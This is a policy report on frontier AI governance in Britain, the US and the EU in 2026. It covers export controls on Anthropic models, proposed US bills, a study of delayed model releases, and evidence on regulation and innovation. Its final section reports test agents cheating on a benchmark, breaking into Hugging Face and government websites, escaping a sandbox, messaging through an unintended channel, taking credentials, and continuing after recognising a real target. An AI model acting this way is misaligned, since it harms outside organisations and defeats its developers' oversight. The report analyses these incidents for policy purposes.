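Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the debate in Washington. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of software weaknesses across major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's senior economic advisers, said the government might ensure that models were released only "after they've been proven safe", and compared the process to drug approval. Trump had inherited a federal testing centre from Biden and taken the word "safety" out of its name. On 5 May the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

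Hassett did not get his approval process. On 2 June Trump signed an order whose text appears in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a review in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency measures a model's cyber abilities with classified tests. If the model passes a threshold, which is also classified, the agency's director designates it a "covered frontier model".
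2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who can use the model early to strengthen the security of important infrastructure.

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or approval. Formally, the arrangement was close to Britain's, since a developer could refuse. But refusing was riskier than in Britain, because the American government is an important customer of these companies and has strong powers over their exports. The government also kept the criteria secret. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models under published legal powers.

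### Anthropic withdraws two models

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more capable cybersecurity model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards. The American government, AISI and private testers had helped the company test those safeguards for thousands of hours. On 12 June, a letter to Anthropic from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that night that the company had switched both models off for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

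According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that someone had shown officials a way round Fable's safeguards, by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic examined a demonstration and found that it had revealed a few minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this, companies could release almost none. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and officials may have had information they did not share. But they published no evidence that would let an outsider decide who was right.

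The administration withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that the models no longer needed an export licence, after a review of the risk that they would reach the wrong users. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had accepted security commitments in exchange. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

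By then the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, but said this was not how it preferred to release models. When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied that the government had given a "green light", saying OpenAI did not need one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

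Critics with very different politics concluded that the arrangement was not voluntary in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that favours technological progress, argued that the voluntary order had created an involuntary system of approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, considered the framework voluntary "in name only". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the unpublished framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question mattered in practice to AISI, which had just lost and regained its access.

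The episode is a serious problem for the hands-off argument, though it does not refute Thierer or Sacks, who could reply that the government should have left Fable alone. It suggests that a government is unlikely to stay out once it believes a model threatens national security. Without a frontier law, it will use whatever other powers it has, which may be poorly suited to the problem. Export controls restrict people by nationality, so a British hospital lost access to Fable on the same day as a hostile intelligence service. A statute could have required officials to give reasons and allowed Anthropic to appeal, although officials in a hurry might have used export controls anyway.

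Keeping the testers independent has also been difficult. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal testing centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. AISI's closeness to ministers raises similar concerns, but the US government, unlike Britain's, is also deciding who may use each model.

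### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress spent most of 2026 proposing AI laws without passing any. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another senator, John Kennedy, was about to propose a compulsory "kill switch", an idea that the newer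 state bills had dropped. Senators said they did not expect any of these proposals to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that had been put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

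| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What a developer must do before release | Meet government safety standards | Obtain approval | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

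The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would cover a risk from internal use that product rules miss. The regulator could limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than five months after OpenAI lifted the limits on GPT-5.6, so several generations of models could appear before those measures applied.

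The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approvals into a legal licensing system. Companies would at least know what they had to do, but Thierer's objection applies most directly to this bill. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave more to developers and outside evaluators and be easier to adapt as testing improves.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a large change from the ten-year moratorium that Republicans wanted in 2025. Passing any of them will be difficult. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and at the end of September Trump still opposed federal legislation. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

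## The study of 375 model releases: what rules cost in access and innovation

Britain buys most of its frontier AI from American companies, and ministers worry that a law could interrupt the supply. Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that it would be counterproductive if Britain took "a regulatory, a legal step" and lost access to frontier models as a result. He gave the same answer when the interviewer asked about compulsory testing before release, according to Faisal in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*.

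### Three claims in one argument

Reynolds's conclusion depends on three claims:

1. Developers would respond to a British law by delaying models or withholding them.
2. Britain would lose a lot if they did.
3. The law would make Britain only slightly safer.

In support of the second claim, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports, he said that without the newest models Britain could lack the technology to deal with the risks they create. A hospital's security team, for example, may need a recent model to find the weaknesses that an attacker with the same model would find. For the third claim, he pointed out that the best models appear first in the United States and some time later in China, so no single country could pass a law to control them. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that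 he also said having rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules.

Reynolds used this argument against two quite different laws. A British law to slow down frontier AI would achieve little, because the work would continue in California and China. But a law requiring tests before release could work without slowing research if developers accepted the tests as a condition of selling in Britain, so the first claim matters much more.

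"Access" here can mean either that people and businesses in Britain can buy a model or that AISI can examine it early. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, for example, AISI was the only body outside America that could judge the model's safety, and it published an evaluation within a week, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington. But most of the evidence on how developers respond to regulation is about customers' access.

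### What the researchers counted

The best evidence for the first claim is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when, if ever, each one reached the EU and Britain with when it reached the United States.

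| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | No wait |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

GovAI ranked models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Even the 71-day delay in Europe applied only to the Claude 3 Opus website. European programmers could build the model into their own products on the same day as Americans.

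Delays also became rarer over time. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial, with proper compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators had explained more clearly how data protection law applies to language models. In early 2026, however, the companies limited a few specialised models, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations. GovAI concluded that American national security policy might by then be a greater obstacle to European access than European regulation.

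### How the researchers assigned causes

Companies rarely fully explain in public why they delayed a product, so the researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main reason in each of the 68 cases. A model that was late in both markets seems to count twice, since 11% of 375 (about 41) plus 7% (about 26) is close to 68. The researchers attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as too little computing power or poor support for other languages, which leaves three with no clear main cause. They call the attribution to regulation tentative and say regulation was not necessarily the only cause.

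In most of the 56 cases, the main obstacle appears to have been data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video were affected more than text models. Meta's 2024 decision to withhold from the EU a version of Llama that could process images, while keeping its text versions available there, fits both patterns. Meta was already dealing with the Irish regulator but feared that regulators in other EU countries could still stop the approval, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators*.

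Other cases are harder to explain. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU or Britain until the end of February 2025. Fortune (2025) carried an article blaming Europe's strict laws. But OpenAI also had to pause new registrations on launch day because of high demand, so a shortage of computing power may have contributed to the delay.

A company also has an incentive to blame regulators for a delay, because this puts pressure on them and sounds better than admitting the product is not ready. When Google, Apple and Meta delayed AI products in Europe, CEPA reported that many European policymakers thought the companies were making a political point. The companies said they were being prudent. Public sources don't show which explanation is right, so the figure of 56 may be too high.

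The count has other limits. A minor update counts as much as a flagship model. All four companies are American, and they might launch first at home even if Europe had no rules. The count also leaves out start-ups that never launched because of regulation, and losing them could do more harm than any delay.

### Would a safety law have the same effect?

If regulation caused the same share of delays in Britain as in the whole set, it affected about 6% of releases over eight years and never affected the model ranked highest at the time. Reynolds is therefore right that companies sometimes withhold models because of the law. But the record does not support the fear that Britain would lose access to frontier models in general.

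The study is also mostly about data protection law, which can make a model risky to sell because of how the company trained it. Removing personal data from a trained model is very difficult. A testing duty is different, because a company can comply by handing over the finished model for a few weeks. The delay would be annoying if a competitor was about to launch, but the company would not have to retrain the model. A law that let a regulator block a model indefinitely would be a much greater commercial risk, and GovAI has no example of one.

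Britain and the EU had broadly the same data protection law for most of the period, yet Britain had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is because the EU enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Similarly, Arnal (2025) argues in *AI at Risk in the EU* that British officials quickly decided Meta could train its AI on users' data, while the EU's complex system of national regulators produced contradictory interpretations. On this evidence, a British frontier regulator could prevent many delays by publishing clear requirements and meeting its own deadlines.

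The comparison also bears on the objection that Britain is too small a market to make demands. If size were decisive, companies should have skipped Britain more often than the EU. But a company that had already done the work for the EU could sell in Britain at little extra cost. A rule that existed only in Britain would require separate work, so GovAI's figures may understate the risk from an unusual British law. They are a better guide to the effects of a law that copied duties developers already have elsewhere.

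John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to consider possible delays when they design rules, according to Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. He does not use the study to argue against regulation.

### The EU's duties, and what has happened since August 2026

The EU now has the kind of law Reynolds warned about. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers do not need official approval to release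 a model.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. But the duties applied for only the last ten months of its data, and the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The researchers warned that enforcement might create new barriers, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. (GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.)

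Since August the Commission's AI Office has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model, and require access to it for that purpose;
- order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The office can fine a company just for refusing an information request (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, far fewer than AISI (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

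So far, developers seem to be complying unevenly rather than leaving. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, examined the summaries of training data that developers must publish. Some did not make clear which models they covered. Google used one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones.

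The duty to report incidents has not kept officials well informed either. In July, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

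Four months is a short time to judge the effect on releases. The AI Office has only just begun using its powers, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The American government also restricted several models during 2026, which may explain delays in models reaching Europe this autumn. Reynolds's first claim will look much weaker if developers accept the AI Office's first demands for access and keep selling in Europe, but he will have his first good example if some withdraw their models instead.

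### Evidence from other kinds of regulation

Older economic research on regulation and innovation includes some alarming results. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Nobody can reliably predict which app will become popular, so fewer launches also meant fewer successes. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run.

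Their weak point is that they have no similar group of apps outside the law to compare against, because GDPR covered apps from all over the world if they had European users. Something else that happened in 2018 could therefore explain part of the fall. Garrett Johnson's *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022), a review of the work on GDPR, lists the lack of a comparison group as a common difficulty, along with uneven enforcement. Johnson still found that most studies show harm to companies, but also found some improvements in privacy. Those are harder to measure in money, and an estimate of lost apps leaves them out.

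*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a better comparison and found a smaller effect. The study used records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European businesses with similar American ones. After GDPR, the European businesses stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing. The researchers estimated that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

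Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour law, much of which applies only to companies with at least 50 employees. If the rules discourage innovation, companies just below the threshold should be reluctant to develop a product that would make them grow past it. The researchers found that fewer of these companies innovated, and that they responded less when demand for their products rose. The researchers estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%.

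The French rules discouraged small improvements but not major inventions, presumably because a major invention is worth the extra regulation. *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2024) found the opposite in Germany, where companies moved from radical innovations towards incremental ones under GDPR. The effect of regulation therefore seems to depend a lot on what the rule requires.

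Some contact with a regulator can help a company. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) studied the FCA's sandbox in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. The FCA admitted companies in groups, so the researchers could compare those that had entered with those that had not yet entered. Companies raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. But the FCA chose which companies to admit, and investors may have treated admission as a sign of quality. Some of the money might otherwise have gone to companies outside the sandbox.

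GDPR affects almost every business and the French rules apply to thousands, but a frontier law would probably bind about a dozen developers, most of them very large. They can afford a compliance team, so the direct damage to innovation should be much smaller than in the app study. The main danger to British start-ups is indirect, because they build products on other companies' models and would suffer if those models arrived late. The French result suggests avoiding duties that begin suddenly at a certain revenue or amount of computing power, because a growing company may decide to stay just below the threshold.

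### Whether regulation makes people trust and use AI

Supporters of a law argue that it could increase innovation by making people more willing to use AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes this view. It says that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged their trust.

Surveys show that the public wants regulation. In *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported on a survey of about 3,500 people in Britain. Of these, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

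But people who say a law would make them more comfortable with AI may not use it more. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, although advanced economies generally have stronger regulators. Business use also varies widely among countries under the same law. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 42% of Danish companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, but only 5% of Romanian ones. Skills, income and the kind of work people do probably affect business use much more than the AI Act does.

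A law could still protect trust by preventing a disaster that would put people off AI for years. That is a plausible benefit, but these surveys cannot measure it.

### What it costs to lose a model

Italy provided a rare test of the second claim. At the end of March 2023 its data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers' output in Italy with output elsewhere in Europe, using hourly records from the code-sharing site GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that get round internet blocks, which probably helped output recover.

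The disruption was therefore sharp but short. It may not be a good guide to 2026, since ChatGPT was then only four months old and companies now use AI agents for much longer tasks. But people in Italy lost a service they were already using. A delayed release is less disruptive because customers keep the models they have.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. The business committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year. Suppose it does, and that Britain then loses the benefit of all AI for 71 days, the time Europeans waited for the Claude 3 Opus website:

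£38 billion × 71 ÷ 365 ≈ £7.4 billion

Now suppose that a frontier law reduces the chance of a disaster costing £740 billion, about a quarter of Britain's annual output, by one percentage point:

£740 billion × 0.01 = £7.4 billion

On these assumptions, the law's benefits would equal its costs if the delay were its only effect. For comparison, British output fell by about a tenth in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

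A delay to one model would cost far less than £7.4 billion, because people could keep using the previous version or buy from a competitor. They would lose only the difference between the new model and the best alternative, and could do some of the work later. If the new model would have increased AI's contribution by a tenth, the delay would cost about £740 million. To justify the delay, a law would then need to cut the chance of the same disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point.

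Reynolds could reply that a bad law would delay more than one model. If every new model came 71 days late, Britain would always be 71 days behind and could lose about £7.4 billion every year. The loss would also grow as people relied more on AI. The committee's estimate implies an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and losing all of that gain for 71 days would cost about £78 billion. The calculation also leaves out security. During a delay, foreign attackers could have a model that British defenders lacked. A law could reduce this problem by letting hospitals, banks and other important organisations use a model while AISI tested it.

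### How much safer a law would make Britain

The calculation assumes that a British law could prevent some of the harm. Reynolds doubts this, and his doubt is partly justified. If someone abroad used a model to design a dangerous virus, the virus could reach Britain even if the model was not on sale there.

A testing law could still help, because a developer that fixes a fault to satisfy a British tester will normally fix it for customers abroad too. But AISI's voluntary tests already lead to fixes and early warnings, so a law would add to them only by covering models that companies would otherwise share late or not at all, and faults they would otherwise leave unfixed. The likely benefit is therefore smaller than supporters sometimes imply. The voluntary tests also make a law less likely to drive companies out of Britain, since a company that already gives AISI early access would have little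 reason to leave because the law required it.

Britain can also lose access without passing any law, as American export controls showed in June 2026. The following month, researchers told MPs that the country could not rely on having the most advanced AI. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports their estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%. Foreign companies run most of the rest and could make it unusable.

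Reynolds also wants to make Britain less dependent on foreign models by building up British AI companies. The Oxford researchers doubt that any middle-sized country could reach the frontier alone. They suggest that Britain secure enough computing power for its most important services and develop models jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. That would take years and a lot of money, but unlike staying out of developers' way, it would protect Britain against an American export ban.

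## The AI agent incidents of 2026: safety and accountability

In 2026, AI agents got into outside organisations' computers while their developers were still training or testing them, and OpenAI never planned to release one of the models responsible. A country can suffer this kind of harm whether or not it has access to the model. Jonathan Reynolds's argument about access doesn't account for this, because he treats frontier AI as a product that Britain either buys or goes without.

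### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 10 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. It had not given them open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol contributed.

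The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. They got onto the internet, shared what they found through an internal service that OpenAI had not intended for messages, and searched other companies' systems for solutions. Most of them already had the right answer, but some had read a public version of the marking code and concluded that the answer alone would not be enough. OpenAI's own version was less strict, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

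The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used other people's accounts on four more services, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first disclosure.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. A team at OpenAI had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had also paused a different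 unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. In each case, the agent's task was to find information hidden on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular, had left a connection open.

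| Model | What the agent did | Harm | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised this in all four runs, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library | 15 real systems ran it; the agent took a security company's credentials and used them to get further in | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
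| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Gained unauthorised access to the application | Stopped |

Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting its review and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic considers this more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing a task it had set them and had false information about their surroundings. That fairly describes the early part of each run, but it fits less well for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real. OpenAI was more critical of its own models, finding that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have encouraged the behaviour in July. AISI had a similar incident in its own cyber tests that month but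 knew of no resulting harm.

### Government websites in three countries

OpenAI and Anthropic could partly explain the July incidents by pointing out that they had asked the models to hack something. That explanation does not work for the September reports, which mostly concerned agents looking for ordinary statistics.

| | Australia | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June; public on 23 September | Public on 25 September | 28 May and 9 June; public on 30 September |
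| System | A statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | Websites of the Education and Commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Library and Archives Canada |
| What the agent was meant to do | Answer questions about Australia in an internal OpenAI test | Find public data | Apparently, find public data |
| Known harm | Access to internal file names and files described as non-public; files written to a server | Access to Census and SEC data; a failed attempt to hack an Education Department site | A failed attempt, with no sign that it compromised any system |
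| Who found it | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI and the research group Transluce | Transluce |
| How it became public | The prime minister told reporters | OpenAI disclosed it | Transluce published a report |

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken far too long to tell his government. OpenAI found the incident in August and notified officials on 10 September, saying it had been checking the facts in the meantime. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

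The OpenAI agent may not have hacked Australia's Medicare portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a page that needed no password. The files Albanese said the agent had written may have been charts the portal produced for anyone who requested them. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, doubted this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has released the logs that could settle the question.

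The Irish Times reports in *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) that the American incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge, and that Altman admitted the company had been slower to disclose incidents than it would have liked. In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026) notes that former officials had warned in August of unintended intrusions like these. The Transluce report *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found agents using aggressive methods on many more American sites, including those of the White House and the Justice Department, but found no case in its data where an agent obtained information that was not already public.

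The Canadian case is the least certain. Transluce thought the agents' methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents in the same period, but did not confidently attribute the hacking attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

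On 26 November somebody attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Britain's state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that it was "an AI-enabled attack", citing its speed and nature.

The government has not said whether AI carried out the attack alone or helped human attackers (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). It has not named a suspect either. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, called the attack deliberate and malicious, which suggests that people were behind it but does not show how much of the work they left to AI. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, the developers were running the agents, and nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations.

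By the end of November, officials had found no evidence that personal data had been stolen. The online service for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, was back after six days, but those for pensions and disability benefits were still offline on 2 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). The department said regular payments continued as normal. But some claimants reported late or missing money, and 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026).

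It is hard to draw a lesson for frontier regulation from this attack until investigators identify the model the attackers used. If it was an open-weight model, a duty on today's leading developers would have made little difference. Shortly before the attack, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but said they were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. That is a good reason to spend money on basic security first.

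### How Britain responded

British ministers became more worried over the autumn but did not commit to a frontier AI law. In August, Narayan said that he would consider compulsory testing, and that the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". On 7 September, he told MPs that frontier agents were increasingly able to act on their own. By 12 October, he said that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks.

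Narayan announced that the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport were planning how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. Officials would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. He described these as first steps and did not say how officials would obtain logs from a developer that refused to provide them. Ministers later tabled a clause on AI developers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

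The government also extended a scheme that uses frontier AI to protect its own systems. In two pilots, 18 departments had found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses in their code. Addressing such weaknesses helps against both hostile attackers and developers' runaway agents, and it needs no new law.

In August the ICO said it regularly engaged with AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and was closely monitoring the hacking incidents, according to IT Pro. It did not announce a formal investigation like the one it had opened into X and xAI over Grok. The ICO would have had no obvious role if an agent had taken no personal data.

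Outside government, the incidents strengthened calls for a law. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* argued in August that the incidents were testing the limits of light-touch regulation, and noted that the DRCF had warned in March about agents secretly colluding. It added that a British AI law might fail in practice because the internet and financial markets cross borders. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, though a lawyer whom Breese quotes thought that this overstated the law. Even if Narayan was right, copyright law would do nothing about agents trained in California that reach British computers.

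### The argument from safety

Supporters of regulation can use these incidents to make a three-step argument. The first step is that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, so neither regulation at the point of use nor a test just before release would have applied in time.

The harm can also reach people who never chose the product. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the security company that ran Claude's malicious software was only scanning new software for threats. A company cannot opt out of a developer's experiments the way someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it. Harm to outsiders is a standard reason for governments to regulate factories and laboratories.

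Finally, the developer holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but it learned whose agents were responsible from OpenAI. The organisations Anthropic contacted did not even know they had been victims. The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that in both cases the party that caused the incident held the main record of it. Outside investigators depend on the developer too. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour, but METR (2026) explains that OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and that OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

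The argument strongly supports requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests properly and report serious incidents quickly. If OpenAI had been required to notify the affected government within 72 hours, the deadline in New York's law, Australia would probably have heard in August. The case for compulsory testing before release, which Reynolds rejected, is weaker because several of these incidents happened during safety tests, and one of the testers was AISI. More testing could cause more incidents unless the law also set standards for the testers.

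### Limited harm, and companies that owned up

Opponents can reply that the harm was small. The agents are only known to have taken credentials, test data and a few hundred rows of a database. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, so ordinary security would have stopped much of what they did.

The known incidents did little harm, but the list has kept growing. In early September Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites. Agents had exchanged over 100 messages on text-sharing sites to solve a problem about cancer statistics in Iowa. OpenAI expects its review of such behaviour to take months. The harm was small partly because the agents were only looking for answers to questions. An agent with the same abilities and a different goal could do much more damage.

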